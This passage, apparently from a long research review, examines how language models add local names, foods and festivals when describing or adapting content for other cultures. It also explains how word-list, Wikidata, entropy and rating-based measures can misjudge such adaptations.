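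Much of this result comes from the method. Each category counts once per answer, so three paragraphs on temples count the same as one sentence on football. Even if every answer mentions architecture, its share can't exceed one divided by the average number of categories per answer. To reach the human figure of 45%, a model's answers would have to cover no more than 2.2 categories on average, which is very few for a general description of a country. If all three models have nearly even vectors, that would also help explain the 0.97 correlation, because subtracting the same uneven human vector from each leaves nearly the same errors.

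The people and the models also answered different questions. People said what mattered to them, while the models responded to requests such as "Tell me everything you know about" a country. Many Italians would probably give a broad overview too if a stranger asked them that. The researchers acknowledge the difference but defend it, arguing that people do make such requests to chatbots.

The survey better supports the researchers' argument that an answer misrepresents a culture if it leaves out tangible things. Buildings, food, clothing and the arts make up about 60% of the labels. One French participant named the baguette, the beret and snails, an Indonesian named the temple of Borobudur, and an Italian named the Colosseum and Vesuvius. A visitor might well have given the same answers. The question may have encouraged such answers by mentioning artifacts first, but it also mentioned practices,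 and people still named far more buildings than customs.

This makes it harder to dismiss regional terms as a tourist's view of a culture. A description of Japan without shrines and temples would omit the kind of thing Japanese participants mentioned most, and a reader in Japan could fairly find it hollow. But this argument is about descriptions of a culture and doesn't extend to every question its members ask. Someone in Rome may consider the Colosseum central to Italian culture and still have no reason to mention it when discussing corruption.

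### A narrower range after pretraining

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to follow instructions, often starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) investigates whether this later training narrows the range of places that models mention.

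The researchers wrote 1,320 questions about culture that name no country, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. In each prompt, they instructed the model to be brief and to choose a place itself. The eight models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. An AI judge extracted the places from the answers and was 98% accurate in a manual check of 264 cases.

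The models chose a country where the language of the prompt is official in 43% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Among other countries, five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini mentioned both equally often. In English, the eight models mentioned Japan about 27 times per 100 questions, more often than the United States. Japan's prominence doesn't fit a simple division between a Western default and everyone else, because models can also favour a non-Western culture as an example.

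To find out when the pattern arises, the researchers compared eight older open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families before and after instruction training, in English only. Raw counts of mentions of both Japan and the United States rose after training. But the versions without instruction training gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions on average, compared with 13 for the versions with it. The table corrects for this using the published averages.

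| Country | Mentions per 100 usable answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| United States | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| India | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Mexico | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Japan's share nearly doubled, while the United States' share hardly changed. The trained models mentioned more countries (149 on average, up from 116), but their answers were more concentrated on a few of them.

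The OLMo developers also publish the version that comes straight after supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of that stage can be separated from that of later training. Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest change. In Olmo-3-7B, it raised mentions of Japan from 35 to 395, or from about 5 to 32 per 100 usable answers, and later training raised the count to 478. In the larger OLMo-2-32B, mentions rose from 61 to 361 and then fell to 221. The untrained models needed a different prompt with worked examples, which could have affected the comparison, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also gave that prompt to trained OLMo models. Japan and the United States remained prominent.

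This is good evidence that later training can narrow a model's choice of country, but only indirect evidence about keyword overuse, because the researchers recorded which places a model mentioned, not how many regional terms it used. Fine-tuning might also narrow the choice of items within a country, so that answers about Mexico keep mentioning tacos and mariachi, but this experiment didn't test that. Its prompts also forced the model to choose a place, unlike an ordinary question about family life.

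### Who is asking

If models adapted to their audience as people do, they would explain less about a place when told that the user lives there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding a line such as "I live in Turkey" to a prompt. The study used GPT-4o and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Aya families, with prompts in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali.

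The models chose locally correct answers more often when the prompt included where the user lived than when it was written in the local language, usually by more than ten percentage points. For example, pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but when the researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. A single local word in the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a city, removed much of the difference.

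When the models wrote stories, the same line made the stories more stereotypical, as rated by an AI judge, and more like one another, although for GPT-4o the increase in resemblance was too small to distinguish from chance. So the models seem to respond to a user's location partly as if it were a request for local colour, whereas a person would take it as a sign that the listener already knows the place. This is an inference from the ratings, because the researchers didn't count regional terms. They also found that adjusting the model's internal activity directly could make answers local with fewer stereotypes and no loss of variety, so a model can use local knowledge without relying on local clichés.

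Whether a chatbot should name local things depends on what the user needs and already knows. A traveller who needs the name on the menu also needs a few words about the dish. A resident of Lima who asks where to take an aunt for lunch needs the names of restaurants and would find an explanation of ceviche odd. If the same resident asks how to contest a parking fine, they need the name of the right municipal office. When a chatbot can't tell who is asking, it can name the thing and explain it briefly, or ask where the user lives if the answer depends on it.

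Researchers who compare chatbots with local people need to tell both groups who the reader is. Otherwise the people may write for neighbours and the chatbots for foreigners, and the keyword count will reflect that difference in audience.

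## How can inserted local terms raise a score built on word lists?

Many cultural scores are based on word-list matching, without a comparison with local people. A study of India is a good test of this method because native raters also graded the models that the researchers had scored with a list.

### The Indian list and its formula

In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) compiled 8,817 culture-specific items from India's 28 states and eight union territories. The items fall into 17 categories, including food (1,419 items), dance forms (1,105), festivals, jewellery and personal names. The researchers collected them with GPT-4o and web searches, and one of the three then checked every item against its source and at least one other, usually a government site.

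They used the list to score how well models adapted American texts for Indian readers. Most of the texts were school maths problems from GSM8K, a benchmark with 1,319 problems in its test set. They tested seven small open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They prompted the models to replace foreign names with Indian ones, convert dollars to rupees and swap foods where it made sense. Each model returned the adapted text and its own record of the terms it had replaced.

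The adaptation score is the share of those replacements that appear on the list:

Adaptation score = (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₙ) / *N*

*N* is the number of replacements, and each *I* is 1 if the new term is on the list and 0 if it isn't. In the paper's example, a model changes muffins to *paratha* (a flatbread), Christmas to Diwali and beer to ginseng. *Paratha* and Diwali are on the list but ginseng is not, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3.

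The formula detects a real mistake here, since ginseng isn't typically Indian. But as published, it checks each term against the whole list, regardless of category, so it would miss a worse mistake. If the model had replaced beer with Kuchipudi, which is on the list but is a classical dance rather than a drink, the score would have risen to 3/3.

The researchers also report a fuzzy match for terms that have no exact match. It accepts a term if its spelling is at least 80% similar to a listed one. This helps with plurals and variant spellings, but it also accepts some unrelated terms. For instance, if the list contains the Indian name Rohan, the Irish name Ronan would barely pass, because the two share four of their five letters in the same order.

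### What the score leaves out

One of the original problems begins, "Billy sells DVDs. He has 8 customers on Tuesday." Llama-3.1-8B turned this into "Rohan sells CDs. He has 8 customers on Diwali." The name and the festival are Indian, but selling CDs has nothing to do with Diwali. Sahoo and colleagues use the example to illustrate surface adaptation, in which a model changes the words but not the situation. A deeper adaptation might have had Rohan selling clay lamps, which people light at Diwali, without changing the arithmetic.

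It isn't clear that the problem needed a festival, since Tuesday also works in an Indian setting and the prompt asked for festivals only where they suited the context. Using Diwali seems to be lexical stuffing, yet it earns a point. Gemma-2-9B kept Tuesday, arguably the better choice, but the researchers' table marks this as a failure to adapt the event.

The score for the text about Rohan's CDs also depends on which changes the model lists. The same text scores 2/2 if the model lists only the new name and the festival, but 2/3 if it also lists the change from DVDs to CDs.

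A replacement can also make the scene implausible. Another problem describes a contest to eat fruit roll-ups, which are flat sheets of dried fruit. One child's share is "two roll-ups wide and 24 rolls up long". Gemma-2-9B replaced the roll-ups with *laddoos*, round sweets, but kept the measurements. *Laddoo* is an obvious entry for a list of Indian foods, but a sheet of *laddoos* two wide and 24 long is hard to picture.

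The other gap is that the denominator counts only the terms a model replaced, so a model can score higher by replacing fewer. Suppose a problem contains five American references. A model that changes only one name, to a listed term, scores 1/1, or 100%. A model that changes all five, four of them to listed terms, scores 80%.

Careful adaptation can even lower the score. The prompt's sample correct answer changes John to Ramesh, muffins to *parathas* and $10 to ₹830. None of the 17 categories covers money, so unless the researchers excluded prices, this answer would score at most 2/3.

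### Match scores and native ratings

Five native raters, from Chhattisgarh, West Bengal, Maharashtra, Delhi and Kerala, each graded 50 adapted problems per model for cultural relevance. A score of 0 means no adaptation, 1 means nonsense, 2 means only the names changed, and 5 means a fully Indian text that needs no further change.

The examples in the raters' instructions show how far the two measures can diverge. The example of a 2 is "Ramesh has 110 coins", adapted from a problem about Gretchen. In the example of a 1, Ramesh plants *gulab jamun* plants, although *gulab jamun* is a fried sweet in syrup. If the list includes both Ramesh and *gulab jamun*, both texts would get a perfect adaptation score.

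The table compares exact-match scores on GSM8K, using the English prompt, with average native ratings. The last column is the squared difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Exact match (rank) | Native rating out of 5 (rank) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.933 (1) | 0.75 (7) | 36 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.855 (2) | 2.32 (3) | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.672 (3) | 1.93 (6) | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.635 (4) | 1.98 (5) | 1 |
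| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.605 (5) | 2.68 (1) | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.563 (6) | 2.24 (4) | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.479 (7) | 2.53 (2) | 25 |

Llama-3.2-1B has the highest match score but the lowest average rating, 0.75. All five raters put it last, one of them in a tie. An average that low suggests that much of what they read was either unadapted or nonsensical.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences add up to 92, and with *n* = 7 models the correlation is

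1 − (6 × 92) / (7 × (7² − 1)) = 1 − 552/336 ≈ −0.64.

The models with more matches tended to get lower ratings. But seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, since two unrelated rankings of seven would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than 10% of the time. The result also depends heavily on Llama-3.2-1B, without which the correlation is −0.43. Fuzzy matches correlate positively with ratings (+0.36), though they cover only the terms left over after exact matching. The evidence gives no reason to treat a high match score as a good sign, though it doesn't establish that it is a bad one.

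The ratings also have problems. The instructions give "Rohan slept 9 hours last night" as an example of a perfect 5 because the text needed no other change. The text about Ramesh and his coins needed no other change either, but it gets a 2. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.21 to 0.59 depending on the model. This may explain some of the closer placings, but it can hardly explain why a model comes first on one measure and last on the other.

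Sahoo and colleagues don't explain how Llama-3.2-1B matched so many terms. It may have made a few safe swaps and reported only those. It may also have copied Ramesh and *parathas* from the prompt, which would probably match whether or not they suited the problem. The researchers have published the models' outputs, so anyone could check.

### The study's AI judges

The study also used two of the tested models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as judges. They scored every model 0.50 to 2.46 points above its native rating. The gap was again largest for Llama-3.2-1B, which the Mistral judge gave 3.21.

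Sahoo and colleagues suspect that name swaps and other surface changes raised the judges' scores, but they didn't test this. The judges' instructions were to give a 2 to a text with only its names changed, so if the researchers are right, the judges failed to apply the scale. Another possible cause is that small models' answers drifted towards the sample answer at the end of those instructions, which gave full marks and praised the text as deeply Indian.

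Inflated scores can still put models in the right order. The Llama judge's ranking correlates with the native raters' ranking at 0.32, and the Mistral judge's at 0.50. Both correlations are higher than the word list's, though they rest on the same seven models. But the Mistral judge's averages all fall between 3.17 and 3.35, so it hardly distinguished good adaptations from bad ones. These results apply to two small models from 2024, and stronger judges need separate tests.

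### When the list changes

A match score can rise when the word list changes, even if the text stays the same. Llama-2-7B's adaptations had an exact-match score of 0.028 with CANDLE, an older list that a program extracted from web pages, and 0.855 with the new list.

Sahoo and colleagues take the increase as a sign of better coverage, and it partly is. But CANDLE's Indian entries cover only clothing, drinks, food, rituals and traditions, while the new list includes about 600 personal names. The prompt's first specific instruction is to change the names, and maths problems contain many of them, so much of the increase may come from crediting the easiest change. The researchers also point out that the new list separates the models more clearly. This makes the score more sensitive, but it can still rank the models wrongly.

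Short lists cause the opposite error, because local knowledge missing from the list earns no credit. Clervilsson and Guo (2026) met this problem in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, where they tested two Mistral models, medium and large, on fill-in-the-blank sentences. They first looked for Haitian items in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, but found only one usable food and five types of music. Native speakers had to write most of the lists.

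The researchers' main score, specificity, is the share of answers that exactly match a listed Haitian item when the sentence mentions Haiti. A valid regional name that isn't on the list counts as a miss. So does a real Haitian town if the model gives its French name and the list has only the Creole one. In sentences that don't mention Haiti, the same mismatch counts as bias towards other cultures. Spelling differences can inflate another measure, the variety of answers to one question, because two spellings of a dish can count as two answers. The researchers corrected such cases by hand where they could.

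The gap format limits stuffing, because a model has room for only one item, but it doesn't ensure that the item is right for the sentence. In one prompt, the gap is for the dish that every Haitian household cooks on 1 January. The correct answer is *soup joumou*, the pumpkin soup that marks Haiti's independence, but the score depends only on whether the answer is on the list of Haitian foods. If *griot*, a dish of fried pork, is on the list, it would score just as well.

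Word lists can still show where a model's vocabulary comes from. Sahoo and colleagues matched each replacement to a state and found that the foods Gemma-2-2B chose came mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, with none from the northeast. A list can support this finding because the finding doesn't depend on how well the model used the words.

### Matching items to Wikidata

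A database with entries in many languages can replace the fixed list. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, for texts of about 50 words, such as one about a person from China having dinner. The prompts were in 13 languages and covered 19 countries and regions, and each model wrote 500 texts per prompt.

GPT-4o mini then picked out the relevant items, such as dishes or book titles, and a program looked up each one in Wikidata. Each Wikidata entry has one code across languages, so "Peking duck" in English and 北京烤鸭 in Chinese count as the same item. Many entries also give a country of origin. The researchers calculated four measures from the results, and stuffing would affect each one differently.

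| Measure | Calculation | Effect of adding well-known local items |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Share of items that are specific (a named dish) and not general ("vegetables") | Rises, whichever country the items come from |
| Diversity | Number of different items | Rises with each new item, but not with repeats |
| Culture specificity | Share of items that come from the country in the prompt | Rises |
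| Culture consensus | Items that appear in both of two languages, divided by all items that appear in either | Rises if the same items appear in both |

Suppose a text about a Chinese dinner mentions rice, tea and Peking duck, and only the duck has China as its country of origin. The text's culture specificity is 1/3. Adding *mapo tofu* and hotpot raises it to 3/5, even if no one would eat all these dishes at one meal. The measure avoids one weakness of the Indian score by counting every relevant item in the text, not only the ones a model reports, so foreign items left in the text lower the result.

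Consensus is as easy to raise. If the English texts mention Peking duck, rice and tea and the Chinese texts mention Peking duck, noodles and hotpot, the two sets share one item out of five, for a score of 0.2, which is about what most of the models averaged. Adding dumplings and *mapo tofu* to both sets raises the score to 3/7, or 0.43. A model could therefore reach a high consensus by repeating the same few clichés in every language.

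Measuring diversity helps catch this. In one set of 500 English texts about an American reading a favourite book, 499 named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. That set would score very well on specificity because the novel is American, but its diversity was only about 1. Reading the measures together makes repetition easy to spot, though a model that can draw on many different local names could still do well on all four.

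Matching items against Wikidata gives some protection against invented ones. Between 26% and 36% of the extracted items, depending on the topic, had no match, and Zhao and colleagues found that many of these were books, songs and dishes that don't exist. But a real dish missing from Wikidata would be dropped too. The researchers describe errors and gaps in Wikidata as rare in practice. That may be true for the languages they tested, but the single usable Haitian food suggests that it isn't true everywhere.

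The deeper problem is that Zhao and colleagues designed the measures on the assumption that people describing daily life in their own region give more detail and name more local things. The research on common ground suggests that people writing for their neighbours may do the reverse. The study compares models, languages and countries with one another, so it doesn't test the assumption. The diversity measure and the keyword part of the Cultural Expressiveness score have no human target, so answers score higher simply for having more variety or more keywords.

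One of the study's main findings is affected by this. Naming a country in the prompt raised specificity most when the prompt was in English, and the researchers conclude that models show stronger cultural awareness in English. But an English text about someone's dinner in Thailand is probably for foreign readers, and a model might add more local dishes for them. The measures don't distinguish between these explanations. They are better suited to finding where a model repeats itself, or where its choice of items changes with the language.

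### Scoring how local a sentence is

The Conceptual Cultural Index needs no list. Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, ask a language model how common the content of a sentence is in each of several countries, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average three runs. The index for a target country *t* is

CCI = *p*ₜ − (average *p* for the other countries),

where *p* is the estimate for each country. Suppose a model rates drinking tea at home at 0.9 for Japan and 0.8 on average elsewhere. The index is 0.1, so the sentence is not very Japanese. If the tea becomes *matcha* and the estimates fall to 0.7 and 0.1, the index rises to 0.6. One regional term has made the sentence much more specific to Japan, which is the correct result, because specificity is all that the index measures.

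The researchers tested the index on 400 short sentences, half about Japanese culture and half general, which GPT-5 wrote and they checked. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, a randomly chosen Japanese sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen general one about 96% of the time. Asking the same model how specific a sentence was to Japan worked equally well. The index clearly outperformed asking with three of the other four models, especially the two with extra training in Japanese.

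Unlike a word list, the index can pick up customs that involve no regional terms. One test sentence describes lifting a small bowl to the mouth, which is ordinary in Japan but may be taboo in neighbouring countries. In principle, the index also resists some misuse of regional terms. A family eating *osechi*, the Japanese New Year food, at a summer beach party would be rare everywhere, so both estimates should be low and the index near 0. That depends on the scoring model rating the whole scene and not just the word *osechi*. The test included no deliberately mismatched sentences, so it doesn't show whether the model does this. Even a correct score would be ambiguous, because a sentence about something common everywhere also scores near 0.

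The index is more useful for sorting test questions than for grading answers. Ohashi and Iyatomi applied it to a Japanese commonsense test and found that more than half of the 1,119 questions scored 0.1 or less, so they had little to do with Japan in particular. Qwen2.5 answered 94.0% of these correctly, compared with 87.3% of those scoring between 0.8 and 0.9. For llm-jp 3.1, a model specialised in Japanese, the drop was smaller, from 96.7% to 94.2%, a difference that the overall averages don't show.

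### Measuring how much a text changes

An earlier approach varied the nationality in a prompt and measured how much the answer changed. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, had six models write children's stories and explain topics for readers of 193 nationalities. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, are now of historical interest.

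The main measure was word edit distance, the smallest number of words added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another, divided by the number of words in the longer text. "Tommy found a shiny apple in the park near school" has ten words, so replacing "Tommy" with "Raj" and "apple" with "mango" gives a distance of 0.2. Any two new words would give the same distance, even if they had nothing to do with India.

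The researchers also looked for words that were frequent in the texts for one country and rare in the others. For GPT-3.5's Indian stories, these included *raj*, *peacock* and *temple*. The top 15 words for Nigeria included Lagos and several Nigerian names, but also *simba* and *zuri*, Swahili words from East Africa. The method shows which words a model associates with a country, but a reader has to notice that some of them come from elsewhere.

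Bhatt and Diaz state that they did not check whether the adaptations were correct, and they call for human evaluation. They also used surveys of national values to test whether countries with similar values got similar texts. The correlations were weak, slightly positive for one survey and slightly negative for the other. The method does show whether a model responds to nationality at all. To rule out chance, the researchers compared texts for different nationalities with repeated texts for the same one, and the texts for different nationalities consistently differed more.

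In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of such a difference comes from names and wording. They collected 4,562 cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, *croissant* and the Chinese for Beijing, from stories and news reports that 12 models wrote in English, French and Chinese. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the language each marker came from. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, 72.1% after translation into English and 55.8% once a placeholder had replaced the names. Guessing would give 33.3%.

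The first drop is unsurprising, because Chinese characters reveal the language. The second drop shows that names supplied about two-fifths of the remaining advantage over guessing. Many of the markers were names of people or places, so replacing names with a placeholder sometimes left the classifier with almost no text to classify. The figures therefore apply to isolated markers, and a whole story might keep more of its cultural character without its names.

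## What stays the same when a model swaps in local names, foods and festivals?

Removing the names from a text shows how much of its local character came from them. Researchers can also track each item as a model adapts the text, recording what the model changes and what it keeps. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) does this with school maths problems and concludes that models replace names, foods and currencies but keep the underlying cultural assumptions. The evidence is strong for the replacements but weaker for the assumptions.

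### Following 6,489 items

Suchdev and Lovato chose 60 GSM8K maths problems from *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025), a study of whether models can still solve such problems in a different cultural setting. Together, the 60 covered all 52 of that study's categories of cultural item. Suchdev and Lovato told the mid-2025 versions of Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a primary-school maths teacher in a certain country, translate each problem and fit it to the pupils' culture, without specifying what to change. The languages were Hindi, Punjabi and Bengali for India, Sindhi and Urdu for Pakistan, and Sicilian and Italian for Italy. This produced 1,260 adapted problems.

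The English problems mention 309 items that a model could change, giving 309 × 21 = 6,489 cases. GPT-4.1 found each item's counterpart in the adapted text, and the researchers checked its matches. The main annotator then gave each case one of five labels. Three of the examples below come from Claude's Sicilian version of a problem in which the tooth fairy pays a girl called Sharon. The examples for "generalized" and "missing" are invented.

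| Label | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Kept the same item | tooth fairy → *Fatina di li denti* |
| Localized | Chose a local item of the same kind | Sharon → Carmela |
| Generalized | Chose something vaguer of the same kind | bagel → bread |
| Type changed | Chose a different kind of item | the sign "$" → the word "euro" |
| Missing | Left the item out | a named shop disappears |

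The labels don't indicate whether a change was appropriate, and the annotators could not have judged that in every language. The main annotator is a native speaker of Urdu and Sindhi and also speaks Hindi and Punjabi. Neither this annotator nor the second, who independently labelled a 15% sample, knows Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. For these languages, they relied on Google's English translations and asked colleagues about ambiguous cases. Their agreement was high, at 0.86 after correcting for chance, and highest for Bengali (0.91), which neither of them knows. High agreement therefore shows that they applied the labels consistently, but not that they understood the adapted texts.

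### What the models changed

The adaptation balance score for a kind of item is the share of cases the models localized minus the share they preserved. It runs from −1 (always preserved) to +1 (always localized).

| Kind of item | Cases | Localized | Preserved | Other labels | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency name | 105 | 94% | 0% | 6% | 0.943 |
| Person's name | 1,176 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0.916 |
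| Food | 126 | 87% | 8% | 6% | 0.786 |
| Currency symbol | 651 | 29% | 1% | 70% | 0.287 |
| Cooking method | 63 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Unit of measurement | 336 | 38% | 45% | 17% | −0.062 |
| Life event, such as a wedding | 105 | 4% | 93% | 3% | −0.895 |
| Role, such as student | 105 | 1% | 99% | 0% | −0.980 |

Scores in the middle of the table are harder to interpret than those at the top and bottom because the score ignores three of the five labels. Suchdev and Lovato describe currency symbols as contested, yet the models almost never kept the dollar sign. The models probably wrote the currency as a word in most cases, which counts as a change of type. Cooking methods score 0 because the models neither localized nor preserved any of them.

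Preserving an item isn't necessarily a mistake. Pupils in Lahore also go to weddings, so a model has no reason to replace one. The paper's main example of a neglected structure is the school grade. The models always kept "third-graders", although Italian pupils attend *terza elementare*, Pakistani pupils Class 3 and Indian pupils Standard 3. But the paper doesn't quote the adapted wording, and an automatic translation could easily turn *terza elementare* back into "third grade". An annotator working from the English might therefore have labelled a correct local term as preserved. "Class 3" is also just a name, which a model could swap in as easily as "Carmela". A deeper check would test, for instance, whether the prices are believable. Five dollars can become five euros, but five rupees would be a strange price for a week's shopping, and none of the labels would record that.

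### How far the models agreed

All three models made the same type of change in 62.5% of cases, and in 33.5% they also chose the same substitute. For example, all three might replace the name Sarah with an Italian one, but one would choose Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara. Suchdev and Lovato infer that a teacher who switches models also changes the cultural world that pupils encounter.

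That may be true, but the 33.5% figure doesn't establish it. Each model adapted each problem only once per language, at a setting that encourages varied wording. The same model might have chosen a different name on a second attempt, so repeated runs are needed to separate differences between models from chance. The differences in general approach are more convincing because they recurred in all seven languages. Claude localized the most, GPT-4.1 preserved the most, and Gemini most often changed an item's type.

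### Measuring variety with entropy

Entropy measures how varied a list is. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the list that each different entry takes up, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

Suppose eight English problems use eight different names. Each share is 1/8, and the entropy is 3 bits. In the Italian versions, Sofia appears four times, Giulia twice, and Marco and Luca once each. The entropy is now

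(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits.

Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally common names that would be just as varied. In this example, that number falls from 8 to about 3.4.

Suchdev and Lovato compared the entropy of the English items with that of the adapted items, translated back into English, in 26 broad categories. Average entropy was lower for the adapted items in all 21 combinations of language and model. The mean drop was 0.206 bits, with a range from 0.062 for Sicilian with Gemini to 0.296 for Hindi with Gemini. In 19 combinations, the drop was too large to attribute to chance.

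Personal names account for about half of the mean drop. Their entropy fell by 2.64 bits, while no other category's fell by more than 0.6. The English problems mention people 56 times, so if each mention counts once, the entropy of the names was at most log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. The drop left an average of at most 3.2 bits, which is the entropy of about nine equally common names.

The smaller drops are harder to interpret. Life events lost 0.59 bits even though the models preserved 93% of them, and the few that changed can't explain a drop of that size. Translation probably merged some words, for example if "wedding" and "marriage" both came back as "marriage". Currency terms lost about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi, but a correct adaptation that turns both "$" and "dollars" into "rupees" would also reduce variety. The study has no teacher-adapted problems for comparison, and teachers might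 reuse favourite names too.

### An egg hunt at Eid and taka in India

In some Urdu and Sindhi versions, an Easter egg hunt became an "egg search competition on Eid", though egg hunts are not part of either of the two Muslim festivals called Eid. The models replaced the festival but kept the activity, much as a model in the Indian study had Rohan selling CDs on Diwali. The Eid version is worse because it gives pupils a false picture of the festival. A better adaptation could have kept the arithmetic and had children count the money relatives give them at Eid.

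This mistake doesn't show up in the labels, because localizing a festival and preserving an activity are each reasonable choices, and the error lies in combining them. Anyone who knows Eid would see it in a single text. But a repeated name like Sofia is fine in any one problem, so the repetition shows only across many.

Suchdev and Lovato's other main example is currency. The prompt for Bengali specified pupils in India, but 77 of the 101 adapted texts (76.2%) used taka, which the researchers took to mean the currency of Bangladesh. The Hindi versions always used rupees. The researchers consider the use of taka a regional mistake that becomes clear only across many texts, since a single case could be a slip.

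Using *taka* may not be a mistake. The word names Bangladesh's currency, but it is also the ordinary Bengali word for the Indian rupee, including in the Indian state of West Bengal. Islam notes in *Taka*, an entry in the encyclopedia Banglapedia, that people in Bengal have always called the rupee by this name. A Bengali problem for pupils in Kolkata should therefore use *taka*, and an annotator who reads it in English translation could easily think it means the Bangladeshi currency. The comparison with Hindi doesn't settle the question, because the everyday Hindi word for the rupee is *rupaya*.

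Counting more texts can't resolve the word's ambiguity. One text with the Bangladeshi currency sign (৳) instead of the Indian one (₹) would be better evidence, but the paper doesn't report which signs appeared. It does mention one Bengali version that replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. Even that is not conclusive, because Indian pupils may well know the song, which is by Rabindranath Tagore, who came from Kolkata.

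### Jamaican couscous

A model can change only so much in a maths problem, because the arithmetic still has to work. Recipes allow more freedom, and people have already adapted many of them. Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *CAN LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, started from 500 dishes, each with recipes from its home country and versions by people from an average of 19 countries. The collection covers 130 countries. The researchers asked eight open models released between 2023 and 2025, including Llama-3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B, for versions from the same countries. Together the models wrote about 1.3 million usable recipes.

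The researchers measured how much each version differed from the original dish, and whether the difference grew with the cultural distance between the two countries. They calculated distance separately from values, language, religion and geography. In the human recipes, versions from more distant countries generally differed more from the original.

The models changed the vocabulary roughly as people did, but not the way words were combined. The share of words that appeared or disappeared was linked to distance about as strongly in most models as in the human recipes, or slightly more strongly. But in the human recipes, this measure had the weakest link with distance. The share of new word combinations, such as two ingredients that never occur together in the original recipes, had one of the strongest, and for every model that link ran in the opposite direction.

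This result may arise partly because the models' recipes were so unlike the human ones that some scores were close to the maximum everywhere. On a measure of overall difference, Qwen2.5 averaged at least 0.995 out of 1 for every variant of a prompt asking for something new or creative, so the score had almost no room to rise with distance. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 averaged between 0.66 and 0.82 and its scores still had a negligible link with distance.

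People who adapted a dish kept nearly all its core ingredients. Their Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous combined ingredients from both countries, while one model's version used mostly Jamaican ingredients and kept little of the Moroccan dish. The six models that followed instructions well left out between 13% and 33% of the usual ingredients, depending on the model and region, even when they wrote recipes for a dish's own country. All six left out the largest share from Middle Eastern dishes.

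All the models also listed ingredients that their cooking instructions didn't use. In adapted recipes, some models properly used fewer than 20% of the listed ingredients. The program may have missed ingredients that the instructions called by another name, but listing a local ingredient without cooking with it is a literal case of lexical stuffing. Even when the prompt specified a country, 15% to 40% of the country names in recipe titles were wrong, such as Morocco instead of Tunisia.

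In the maths problems, the models kept the activity and replaced the names, while in the recipes they kept the name of the dish but replaced much of what made it that dish. The recipe study is limited to English, and nobody cooked the recipes or asked people from the countries concerned to judge them.

### Clay pots and falling leaves

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked whether a model reasons within a culture or translates a dominant worldview into local wording. They told a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in a given culture and to avoid clichés. They paired each of five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) with the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil and no country. The model made 20 attempts at each pairing, which gave 600 metaphors, all in English.

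Seventeen of the 20 metaphors for death in India described a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky, an image from the Hindu philosophy of Advaita Vedanta. Most of the metaphors for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The researchers measured variety as the average cosine distance between metaphors, where 0 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.066 for death in India and 0.076 for death in China, but 0.221 for success in India, for which the metaphors ranged from stepwells to musical training.

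The published figures, averaged over the five concepts, are 0.206 with no country named and between 0.139 and 0.161 with one named. Naming any country therefore narrowed the range of metaphors. The United States had the lowest average, so the narrowing was not specific to non-Western cultures.

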